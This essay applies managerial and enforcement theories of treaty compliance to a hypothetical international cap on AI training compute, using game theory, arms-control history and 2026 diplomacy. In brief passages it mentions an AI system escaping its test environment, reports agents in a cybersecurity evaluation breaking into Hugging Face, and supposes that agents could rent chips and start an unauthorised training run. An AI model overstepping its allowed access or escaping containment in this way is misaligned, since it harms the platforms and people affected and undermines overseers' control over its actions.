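# Managerial and enforcement theories of treaty compliance, applied to AI

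## What treaty compliance means and what an AI agreement would ask

Theories of treaty compliance try to explain why states keep or break their agreements, and how the other parties should respond to a breach. Two have shaped the debate since the 1990s. Scholars of the managerial school think most breaches are unintended, and that the best responses are openness, consultation and practical help. Scholars of the enforcement school think a demanding agreement lasts only if a violator expects to lose at least as much as it gains.

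Suppose that a group of states has agreed to cap the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Two years later, inspectors find that a laboratory in one member state carried out a training run well over the cap. The government explains that the laboratory trained the model in three stages, each under the cap, that the treaty is vague about whether stages count together, and that none of the eleven staff at the ministry in charge noticed. A managerialist would see a badly drafted rule and an overstretched ministry, and would want the parties to agree on how to count stages, send engineers to help, and set a deadline for correcting the violation. An enforcement theorist would point out that a government that had planned the violation would give the same explanation, and that this government now has the model. The enforcement theorist would therefore want the other states to take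 something away from it, perhaps by cutting off its supply of chips or by resuming their own training. If the other states misjudge the government's intent, they may punish an honest mistake and drive out a member that would have stayed, or help a cheat and give it the months it needs to gain from the violation.

Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, treats it as a puzzle that governments keep agreements at all, since doing so can burden them in the short term and enforcement by a world authority is unlikely. Yet they mostly seem to keep them. The American international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in *How Nations Behave* that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", and that they keep nearly all their commitments nearly all the time. He took this as evidence that international law matters. Simmons notes that even Hans Morgenthau, a leading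 realist (realists explain what states do by power and interest), agreed that states had usually observed the law, but he attributed this to shared interests and the prevailing balance of power.

The record of treaty compliance is more an impression than a statistic, because calculating a rate requires a denominator and Simmons doubts that anyone can say what it should be. It is unclear, for example, whether each day that a state refrains from invading its neighbour should count as an act of compliance.

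### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance means behaviour that matches what a treaty requires, whatever the reason for it. The political scientist Oran Young, quoted by Simmons, counts behaviour as a violation when it "departs significantly" from what the rule prescribes. The word "significantly" leaves room for argument, as do most treaty texts. Compliance differs from implementation, which means passing laws and setting up agencies to put a treaty into practice. A state can do all of that and still miss its target, or meet the target without doing any of it. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states came into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties only because their industrial output collapsed and pollution fell with it.

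That example comes from Raustiala (2000), *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, which is largely about the gap between compliance and effectiveness, the degree to which a treaty changes behaviour or solves the problem it was made for. Raustiala prefers to measure the change in behaviour, because many other things affect whether a problem goes away. A treaty can fail even this modest test while every party obeys it. For most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was close to perfect, and the quotas changed almost nothing. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, and it may have far exceeded even these quotas. Henkin's sentence can be read the same way. If states write rules that mirror what they already do, they will observe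 almost all of them almost all of the time, and the rules will have no effect.

A treaty can have full compliance and no effect. Suppose ten states agree that nobody will carry out an AI training run larger than 100 units of computation, but none of them had planned a run larger than 60 units during the life of the treaty. Inspectors visit every year and find all ten states in compliance, yet every run takes place exactly as it would have without the treaty.

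Now suppose the same states set the limit at 40. Seven cut their largest runs from 60 units to 40, and the other three only get down to 45. Compliance has fallen to 70 percent, but the largest run in every country is at least a quarter smaller than it would have been. Raustiala finds this pattern in domestic law too. Los Angeles never met the ozone limits of the US Clean Air Act, but the number of days it exceeded them fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999.

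A limit of 100 units and a limit of 40 differ in depth. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), the founding statement of the enforcement school's reply, defines the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. With a limit of 100, the invented treaty has a depth of zero. With a limit of 40, its depth is 20 units, or a third of what each state had planned. The average cut is only 18.5 units, but depth depends on what the treaty requires, whatever the parties deliver.

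A treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes: the situation on the day of signing, or a projection of the earlier trend. These may give similar answers for tariffs but can give very different ones for AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a country's stock of AI computing power as doubling every six months. A treaty that froze this stock at its present size would have no depth compared with the day of signing. Compared with the trend, however, it would leave each country after two years with a sixteenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had. By that measure, a freeze would be one of the deeper arms control measures anyone has proposed.

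Some scholars have therefore concluded that researchers should stop studying compliance and look only at effects. Putnam (2019) calls that an over-correction that makes it harder to see how law affects behaviour. Compliance also matters in an agreement among rivals because a state that falls short can gain an advantage over those that comply. When Los Angeles narrowly misses an ozone limit, its residents still breathe better air than before, and no other city gains an advantage over them. In the invented treaty, the three states that stopped at 45 units now have larger models than the seven that complied. If those models confer power, the seven will care more about the five units the others failed to cut than about the fifteen they did cut, and the seven may not stay at 40 for long.

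### Two games

Whether they do stay depends on what each state wants, which game theory can express compactly. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each restrain their AI development or advance. Gan assigns a letter to each of the four possible outcomes for a country. T is an unanswered breakout, in which the country advances while the other holds back and does not respond in time. C is mutual restraint. R is a race in which both advance. S is the outcome for a country that restrains itself while the other advances.

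In a prisoners' dilemma, each country ranks these results T, C, R, S, from best to worst. The numbers in the table show only this ranking. A's result comes first in each cell.

| Prisoners' dilemma | B restrains | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | C, C (3, 3) | S, T (1, 4) |
| **A advances** | T, S (4, 1) | R, R (2, 2) |

Suppose two rival governments, A and B, each choose whether to advance or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by advancing and 3 by holding back. If B advances, A gets 2 by advancing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, though both would have preferred the 3 each from holding back together. Signing a treaty does not help unless it changes at least one of these payoffs. Trust does not help either, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still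 gain by cheating.

An assurance game differs only in that each country prefers mutual restraint to getting ahead, so the order becomes C, T, R, S.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | C, C (4, 4) | S, T (1, 3) |
| **A advances** | T, S (3, 1) | R, R (2, 2) |

If B restrains, A does best to restrain as well. If B advances, A does best to advance. Mutual restraint is stable once both countries expect it, but so is the race, and what decides between them is confidence. Let *p* be the probability that A attaches to B's restraint. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and advancing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A holds back if *p* is above one half. With the letters in place of the numbers, the condition is

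*p* > (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

The worse it is to stop alone, the more confident a country must be that the other will stop too. If S, the payoff for stopping alone, were −7 instead of 1, A would have to be more than 90 percent sure that B would stop. Two governments could therefore both prefer a pause and still race, because neither is sure enough that the other will stop.

Much of the disagreement between the two schools is about which of these tables describes the world. In an assurance game, the managerial remedies address the underlying problem, because openness and clear rules raise *p*. In a prisoners' dilemma, they don't reduce the temptation to cheat, so something else has to make cheating less valuable. Downs and colleagues say the punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it. In the first table, that means a loss of at least 1, the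 difference between T and C. Downs and colleagues also mention a suspicion that theorists on their own side overrate enforcement because they are fond of the prisoners' dilemma.

A penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance game. In Gan's model, a country that advances in secret risks discovery, and if the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, which leaves both with R. With the numbers of the first table, cheating then yields 2 if it is discovered in time and 4 if it is not. Once the chance of timely discovery reaches one half, the cheat can expect no more than the 3 it would have had from restraint, so mutual restraint becomes stable. The race remains stable too, as in an assurance game. Monitoring works here only because a response follows it. If nobody acts on an inspector's report, cheating still yields T, which is 4.

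Commentators on AI usually invoke the prisoners' dilemma. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood 2026) describes AI laboratories and governments as locked in a classic one because nobody wants to slow down alone. But that reluctance fits both tables, since S is the worst result in each. Which table applies depends on whether a government would carry on if it knew for certain that its rival had stopped.

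### What an AI agreement could regulate

Most proposals start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Governments worry about what a model can do, but that is hard to define in a treaty and harder to inspect than chips and data centres, which are physical objects. Gan describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development (work on the most capable models) for five years. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise maintain that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. An agreement might also oblige members to report incidents, such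 as an AI system escaping from its test environment. These duties need not all create the same incentives. Two rivals may both gain from hearing about each other's accidents and have little to gain by hiding their own, while a cap on training compute creates the temptation to cheat that T stands for.

The United States and China would have to join because together they dominate frontier AI development, but they would probably not be enough. According to Mahmood, most of China's computing power comes from smuggled American chips and from chips that Chinese users reach remotely, so a count limited to chips inside the two countries would miss some of those that China uses. States that host large data centres would have to admit inspectors, and states that make chips or chipmaking equipment would have to track sales.

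No treaty limiting the development of frontier AI was in force in December 2026. At a Washington summit in September, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days later, President Trump and technology executives announced an accord, which The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes as a voluntary pact with companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have gone further, calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its 2027 presidency of the G20. But Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November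 that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Trump and Xi reached one understanding in Shenzhen, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". That is probably why they could agree, since it made the understanding a shallow one. Both governments can honour it and use the incident channel while their companies train models as fast as they can, whereas a cap on training compute would require the companies to slow down.

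## The managerial theory: ambiguity, incapacity and delay

The managerial theory is largely the work of the American lawyers Abram Chayes, who taught at Harvard, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that governments seldom set out to break a treaty, and they expanded the argument into a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). The argument concerns regulatory treaties, which manage a problem such as air pollution or the spread of nuclear weapons over many years, often by changing what companies and individuals do. A treaty capping training compute would be of this kind.

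### Why governments mostly comply

Simmons doubts that anyone can calculate a rate of compliance, and Chayes and Chayes think no evidence could settle how often states comply. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and Chayes and Chayes see no way to weigh the three borders it respected against the two it crossed. They therefore treat as assumptions both Henkin's claim that nearly all states nearly always comply and the realist claim that states comply only while it serves their interests. They adopt Henkin's because it is more useful to someone trying to improve compliance. People who start from the realist assumption tend to look only for rewards and punishments, and to miss the committees, reports and negotiations that produce most compliance in practice.

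Chayes and Chayes give three grounds for expecting compliance: the economy of decisions, the interests that go into a treaty, and the pull of norms. The first applies because governments have few people to analyse policy and cannot recalculate the costs and benefits of every commitment each week. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it by default, and anyone who proposes an open violation must work hard to persuade the others. Chayes and Chayes add that this default holds only until there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. In frontier AI, circumstances change every few months, so heads of government would probably keep asking whether a cap still made sense.

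No state has to sign a treaty that does not serve its interests, and negotiating helps governments work out what those interests are. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department cleared its draft position with nine other bodies, including the Commerce Department and NASA. When a treaty is often violated, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the original bargain did not reflect the interests of the states bound by it. They concede that a state's incentives can change between signing a treaty and carrying it out, especially if the state gave up a lot in the negotiations.

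Their evidence that norms influence governments is circumstantial. They argue that governments would not draft treaties so carefully unless they expected the words to constrain them. They also imagine the Soviet Union building a missile defence system. Without a treaty, the United States would have responded with some military or political move of its own. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted such systems, the same construction would have damaged every part of the relationship for years. This example is less about duty than they suggest, because a government that complies for fear of enraging its rival is weighing consequences, as a realist would expect.

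Chayes and Chayes argue that deliberate violations are rare, and they cite the political scientist Robert Keohane as support. Keohane searched two centuries of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which the United States seriously considered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. The enforcement school's reply is close to the objection that the number would also be small if the United States had rarely signed inconvenient agreements.

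Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous text, limited capacity and the time that change takes, rather than to deliberate violation. As lawyers, they regard these as defences. If a state acted in good faith and the other parties accept its explanation, it has not, strictly speaking, violated the treaty.

### Ambiguous rules

Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and when they foresee one that divides them, they often choose words that each side can read its own way. The Reagan administration faced this problem when it wanted to develop missile defences in space. Congress insisted on the traditional reading of the ABM treaty, which ruled out testing the "components" of such a system. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to review every proposed test. The unit concluded that each item, as it would be tested, could not work as a component, usually because it had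 too little power, so the administration maintained that it was obeying the treaty. But the unit's rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and outsiders could not necessarily see the features that made a test lawful. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same argument from Moscow.

The term "training run" could cause similar trouble. Suppose a treaty caps a run at 100 units of computation. A laboratory uses 60 units to generate practice material with an older model, 90 to train a new model on text, and 40 to teach the new model to solve problems by trial and error. The run comes to 90, 130 or 190 units, depending on which steps count. The laboratory's lawyers could defend the lowest figure in good faith, and a rival's lawyers could do the same for the highest. Deciding what to count is harder if the laboratory combines several smaller models, or buys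 a finished model abroad and trains it further.

A ban on certain kinds of research would be vaguer still. States might agree not to work on more efficient training methods, because these would let a laboratory build a stronger model without exceeding the cap. But engineers trying to make a model cheaper to run for customers may well find ways to make it cheaper to train, and researchers who study how models deceive people need capable models. Depending on how strict the reviewer was, all of this work could be allowed or almost none of it.

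More detailed drafting reduces ambiguity only up to a point. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was two or three pages long. START, a later treaty on cutting nuclear arsenals, was the size of a telephone book, because the United States had come to favour detail that left less room for interpretation. But a long list of prohibitions lets parties argue that anything not on the list is allowed. Chayes and Chayes compare this to the American tax code, whose precision creates loopholes that someone must keep closing. They suggest that a treaty can instead give one of its own bodies the power to interpret the text, as the International Monetary Fund's agreement does, or put technical matters in an annex that the parties can change by vote. An AI treaty's definition of a training run would belong in such an annex, because it might need revising several times a year and ratification is too slow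 for that.

Ambiguity also helps governments that want to evade a rule. Chayes and Chayes admit in a footnote that good faith and evasion are often both present. The ABM treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the American silence had encouraged this.

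### Governments that cannot deliver

Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments carry out such tests. Cutting sulphur dioxide by 30 percent is harder. Power stations and drivers produce the gas, so the government has to pass a law, write regulations and make thousands of people obey them. Chayes and Chayes would hold a government responsible for failing to pass the law, but they are more forgiving if the regulations or their enforcement fall short, since even rich countries have struggled to build systems they could trust to work. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, among other countries, although these two governments were presumably among the most willing and able to control such exports. The smuggling of American chips into China, which Mahmood describes, is a similar problem.

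With AI, the largest gap in a government's capacity may be in monitoring its own country's laboratories. A ministry can count buildings and read electricity meters, but it learns what the chips are computing mainly from the company that runs them. It could therefore certify in good faith, but wrongly, that nobody had exceeded the cap. Local authorities may make this worse. A province or an American state that has attracted a data centre for the jobs and tax revenue has little reason to look closely at what happens there, and the national government that signed the treaty may depend on local reports.

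AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could put a state in breach of a treaty without any official or employee having decided to breach it. Chayes and Chayes had no reason to consider this possibility in the 1990s. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, later investigated the incident. If agents like these rented chips and started a large training run that breached a treaty, the government could truthfully plead incapacity, but the new model would still exist. The other parties might reply that the government chose to let the company run the agents.

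Chayes and Chayes mostly had developing countries in mind when they proposed help as the remedy for incapacity. The United States and China have plenty of money and engineers. Their regulators are more likely to lack legal access to company systems and reliable ways to check a computation without exposing trade secrets. Foreign experts could help with the technical part, but each government would be reluctant to install monitoring equipment designed by its rival. A government might also prefer not to know what its laboratories are doing, and so leave its ministry unable to inspect them. Other countries would struggle to distinguish this from real incapacity.

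### The time a treaty takes to work

Chayes and Chayes warn against judging compliance at a single moment, because the changes that regulatory treaties require take years. They also defend treaties that start out weak. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperating on research and exchanging information. Two years later, as scientists came to agree that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, destroy ozone, governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their consumption of CFCs by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to end it by the same date. The convention started the process that led to this phase-out, though a critic could fairly have called it empty in 1986.

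An AI agreement would start with many chips already installed and, most likely, no inspectorate. The parties would have to hire inspectors who understand data centres, agree on what the inspectors may open, and let them make a first inventory. A laboratory halfway through a large training run when the treaty took effect might go over the cap before anyone had settled how to measure it. A reasonable treaty would allow for this with a transition period.

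That period would have to be much shorter than in earlier treaties. START gave the parties seven years to make their cuts, in phases of three, two and two years. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow more than 16,000-fold in seven years. Even eighteen months without inspectors would let a country's stock of computing power grow eightfold, unless the treaty had stopped purchases immediately. The ozone negotiators began with a weak treaty and strengthened it later. Governments that did the same with AI might strengthen their treaty only after their laboratories had trained the models it was supposed to prevent. They might do better to start with a crude measure that takes effect immediately, such as a halt to chip deliveries, and refine it later.

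### Reporting, review and help

The managerial remedies follow from this diagnosis, and they begin with parties reporting on their own conduct. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties report how much of each chemical they consume every year. Under an AI treaty, they might list their large clusters of chips and the training runs carried out on them. The treaty's secretariat and the other parties then review the reports, and they can learn as much from a missing report as from a bad one. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had reported in full. The parties set up a group of experts to respond to the problem. The group found that most of the members that hadn't reported in full were developing countries without the technical knowledge to collect the data, and it recommended ways to help them. According to Chayes and Chayes, these efforts had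 some success.

If the review finds a problem, the parties ask the government concerned to explain it. If the rule is unclear, they can agree on what it means or send the question to a tribunal. If the government lacks money or expertise, they can provide some. The Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose members promised developing countries significant funds towards the extra cost of complying. If the government needs more time, the parties can agree on a schedule. Chayes and Chayes call the persuasion used throughout this process "jawboning". Officials, other governments and campaigners keep questioning the state's reasons, in private and in public, until it changes its behaviour or runs out of excuses.

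Chayes and Chayes argue that persuasion works because a modern state needs to be a member in good standing of the organisations that run much of international life. Richard Smith, the lead American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told them that going back on an American commitment about aid was "the hardest thing he had ever had to do". Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty*, finds this a perceptive account of how diplomats feel, but doubts that shame about breaking one's word is equally strong in every culture. Smith did go back on the commitment, which suggests that even strong shame does not always keep diplomats to their word.

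The managerial approach is popular. *Compliance Control* (Ulfstein, Marauhn and Zimmermann, 2007) found strong managerial elements in virtually all the human rights, environmental and arms control treaties it examined. This popularity is weak evidence that the approach works, because governments that only wanted to avoid penalties themselves would also favour consultation over penalties.

### The case against sanctions

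Chayes and Chayes object to sanctions mainly on practical grounds. They write in *The New Sovereignty* that the power to impose them is "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted", and unlikely to work when used. Economic sanctions cost the country that imposes them as well as the target, and are hard to organise. Chayes and Chayes also think sanctions are unfair. A great power usually has to lead them, so some violators escape punishment and the penalties lose legitimacy. They add that a system that can secure obedience only through extensive coercion is rightly seen as authoritarian.

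Yet several of the examples used to support the managerial theory involve threats. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan gave up building plants to reprocess nuclear fuel, which can yield material for bombs, because of American pressure. The International Whaling Commission spent years urging Japan to join a moratorium on whaling, and Japan agreed when the United States threatened trade sanctions. Japan also accepted a ban on ivory imports in 1989, after the United States had hinted at sanctions and other governments had indicated that they might not hold their next conference in Kyoto. All three governments depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection. Neither the United States nor China depends on the other to that degree, though China's reliance on American chips comes closest.

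### How much compliance is enough

Chayes and Chayes think treaties can work much like speed limits on American interstate highways, where drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police mostly leave them alone. Under such a treaty, the parties aim for an "acceptable level of compliance", meaning that they keep violations to a level they can live with. Governments settle that level through politics, and it varies with the treaty, the violation and the country responsible. They can't set it as an economist would recommend, by spending on enforcement until the last bit of extra compliance is worth exactly what it costs, because nobody can measure these quantities.

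The United States regarded the Krasnoyarsk radar as a clear breach of the ABM treaty. It complained for years and linked the dispute to progress on new arms agreements, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences. The ivory ban was more fragile. Japan had a legal right to opt out, but the ban might have collapsed if such a large importer had done so, and other governments pressed it hard to accept. From cases like these, Chayes and Chayes conclude that theorists worry too much about free riders, who enjoy a treaty's benefits without complying with it. The other members usually keep to the treaty because it still benefits them on balance, unless defections reach a critical level or a major state commits an especially serious violation.

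Under an AI treaty, a single secret training run might give one party a decisive lead. The parties could tolerate late reports, miscounted chips and a few runs slightly over the cap, but not a violation of that kind. The acceptable level of compliance would therefore have to be close to perfect for the largest runs and could be much lower for the rest. The Carter administration applied a similar standard to arms control, considering verification adequate if the United States could detect a significant evasion in time to respond effectively. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to work out how large a run a country could hide, and for how long.

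### Deliberate violations

Chayes and Chayes accept that some violations are deliberate. A government may break a treaty because circumstances have changed, or it may have signed a human rights treaty to please its critics with little intention of keeping it. They would respond by exposing the violation. As the other parties clarify the rule, offer help and allow more time, they take away the government's excuses, until it has to either comply or openly defy the treaty. Chayes and Chayes think even a powerful state finds this position very uncomfortable. The Soviet Union claimed for years that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

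A government that expects to end up in this position has less reason to cheat, so the likelihood of discovery is a deterrent. Antonia Chayes (2006), writing on arms control and verification, still counted both deterrence and reassurance as critical functions. But the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar could last for years because the radar did little harm in the meantime, whereas a country that had secretly trained a powerful AI model could use it while the dispute went on.

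Perez considers Chayes and Chayes "remarkably sanguine" about how far transparency reduces the temptation to cheat, and discusses North Korea, which they had cited as a country that could not fully resist international pressure. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but put off the required inspection agreement until 1992. When inspectors asked to see suspect sites, it announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. Under pressure it suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its reactors in return for energy supplies and the promise of new reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted about eight years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

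## The enforcement theory: deeper agreements need stronger penalties

The managerial school argues that penalties hardly matter, because states mostly keep their treaties and seldom punish one another. Downs and colleagues accept the evidence but not the conclusion. They think compliance is high and punishment rare mainly because most treaties require states to do little that they would not have done anyway. A state gains almost nothing by breaking such a treaty, so even a weak threat deters it. They see very little evidence that states would keep a demanding treaty if the penalties were just as weak.

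They explain the mistake with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting the music budget does any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now hold 75 percent fewer rehearsals, and to fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. The orchestras in both districts make very few mistakes, and she concludes that rehearsals serve only to enrich music teachers. But an orchestra with little time to rehearse does not want to embarrass itself, so it may well play Haydn instead of Mahler, whose music is harder. She cannot learn anything about the cuts by counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

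Few governments would spend years negotiating an agreement that they expected the parties to break all the time, so most existing treaties are ones that states find easy to keep. This selection effect makes high compliance hard to interpret. It might mean that states will keep any treaty without the threat of penalties, or that they only make treaties that need no penalties. To find out which, a researcher has to know how difficult the treaties are to keep, and the measure of that difficulty is depth.

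The rarity of punishment is also weak evidence that penalties are unimportant. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that if a penalty deters violations, nobody has to impose it. Researchers can't learn much by counting the disputes that governments settle through talks, because the prospect of a penalty may have influenced those settlements, just as the prospect of a trial affects a plea bargain.

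Some treaties need no penalties. Once states have agreed on how to transfer money between banks or report a nuclear accident, none of them gains by following a different rule. Theorists call these situations coordination games. In a prisoners' dilemma, by contrast, a state can gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues argue that governments keep treaties that address such dilemmas shallow because they cannot or will not provide the enforcement that deeper ones would need. In a large group, each member would prefer that someone else impose the sanctions.

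Leaders may also want weak penalties so that they can occasionally break an agreement themselves. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the rules of world trade from the late 1940s until 1995, they knew that they might want to protect a politically powerful industry in a bad recession. They couldn't predict when this would happen, and they feared that rivals would abuse an explicit exemption. Downs thinks they therefore settled on penalties high enough to discourage constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when it mattered most. A government that cannot predict what its AI laboratories will discover has a similar reason to want light penalties in a treaty on training compute.

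### How long a punishment must last

The connection between depth and punishment comes from a prisoners' dilemma that the same states play repeatedly. As before, *T* is the payoff for cheating while the other side complies, *C* is the payoff for mutual restraint, and *R* is the payoff in a race. Suppose the other side discovers a violation after one period, stops complying for *n* periods, and then returns to the treaty along with the violator. Governments value future payoffs less than present ones, so each multiplies the next period's payoff by δ (a number between 0 and 1), the payoff after that by δ², and so on.

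Over the period of the violation and the *n* periods of punishment, a government that complies gets

*C* + *C*(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

while a government that cheats gets

*T* + *R*(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

After that, both get the same. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

*T* − *C* ≤ (*C* − *R*)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

The left side is the violator's one-time gain from cheating, and the right side is its loss from punishment. The violator loses *C* − *R*, the benefit of cooperation, in each period of punishment, and later losses count for less.

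In the prisoners' dilemma described earlier, *T* was 4, *C* was 3 and *R* was 2, so a violation gains 1 and each period of punishment costs 1 before discounting. If δ is 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent, one period of punishment costs the violator 0.95, slightly less than the gain. Two periods cost 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 1.85, which is enough to outweigh it.

A deeper treaty usually increases the gain from cheating relative to the benefit of cooperation. The table shows the shortest punishment that deters cheating for increasing values of this ratio, (*T* − *C*)/(*C* − *R*), with δ still at 0.95.

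| Gain from cheating, as a multiple of one period's benefit from cooperation | Periods of punishment needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 18 | 58 |
| 20 | No length is enough |

When the ratio rises from 5 to 10, the punishment must be two and a half times as long, because the extra periods lie further in the future and deter less. Even an endless punishment removes only the equivalent of δ/(1 − δ), or 19, periods of cooperation, so this threat alone cannot sustain a treaty with a higher ratio.

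Downs and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100 percent without a treaty. The treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage, and δ is again 0.95. Deterring cheating on a 5 percent cut requires the threat of two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, and even the threat of endless punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19 percent. This is because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts deepen. In the formula they use to approximate a government's preferences, doubling the cut quadruples the gain from cheating. The 37.19 percent limit depends on the payoffs they chose and does not apply to real tariffs.

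In this model, a more severe punishment is a longer one, but real governments have other options. Downs mentions fines, withheld loans, the recall of diplomats and a halt to talks on an unrelated subject. A penalty has to cancel the violator's gain, so making the violator compensate its victims may not be enough. If a company's pollution saves its country $20 million but does $2 million of damage abroad, a government that only has to pay for the damage will let the company keep polluting.

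The model also assumes that everyone knows when a violation has happened. If inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, automatic retaliation can start a spiral of counter-retaliation even though no one broke the agreement. Downs would require more evidence before the parties punish anyone, and make the punishment heavier. He admits that this is hard for politicians, whose opponents will accuse them of ignoring violations while they wait for proof.

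AI could undermine the threat of punishment in two ways. First, a government that expected a secret lead to be decisive would give little weight to later periods, since its rivals might be unable to punish it by then. If δ were 0.4, even endless punishment would take away only two-thirds of the value of one period's cooperation, too little to deter the mildest temptation in the table. Second, in the model, the violator gets *R*, the payoff from an ordinary race, once the other side responds. But a country that keeps the model it trained in secret starts that race ahead, so it loses less than *C* − *R* in each period.

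### How deep treaties have been

If the enforcement theory is right, deep treaties without penalties should be rare. Downs and colleagues look first at arms control. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was not building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both countries could add missiles on submarines and improve the weapons they had. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let the number of missiles with several separately aimed warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985. Each side's total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles allowed on bombers, could rise by 50 to 70 percent. The limits closely matched what both governments already planned to build.

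Two later treaties are harder for the theory to explain. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START, in 1991, cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Neither included penalties. Downs and colleagues accept that deep agreements with little enforcement exist, but they doubt that these two were as deep as they appear. They measure depth against what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaties, which may have been much less than before because the Soviet system was collapsing. They liken using earlier Soviet behaviour as the baseline to measuring NATO's achievement by comparing Germany's behaviour as a member with its behaviour during the war.

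This argument is more convincing for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF treaty, signed four years before the dissolution. It also makes the theory difficult to refute, because whenever a deep treaty holds without penalties, the theory's defenders can say that the parties no longer wanted what they gave up. A better answer is that these treaties were enforced, under the defenders' broad definition, because both governments knew that either could respond to a violation by building missiles again.

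The Montreal Protocol is one of the managerial school's best examples, but Downs and colleagues think it was also shallow. They cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol formalized cuts in CFCs that polluters were already prepared to make. Most of the reductions came before countries ratified it. Downs adds that large American producers, including DuPont, had quickly developed substitutes, which gave them a reason to lobby for a treaty against the older chemicals.

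Chayes and Chayes's history supports a different reading. In three years, the parties raised their target from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out, and measuring depth at signing misses this. The early reductions are also ambiguous evidence. Companies that expect a treaty may switch to substitutes before it takes effect, because a substitute is a better investment if governments are about to restrict the original. Nobody knows how fast CFC production would have fallen without the negotiations, so the protocol does not clearly support either school.

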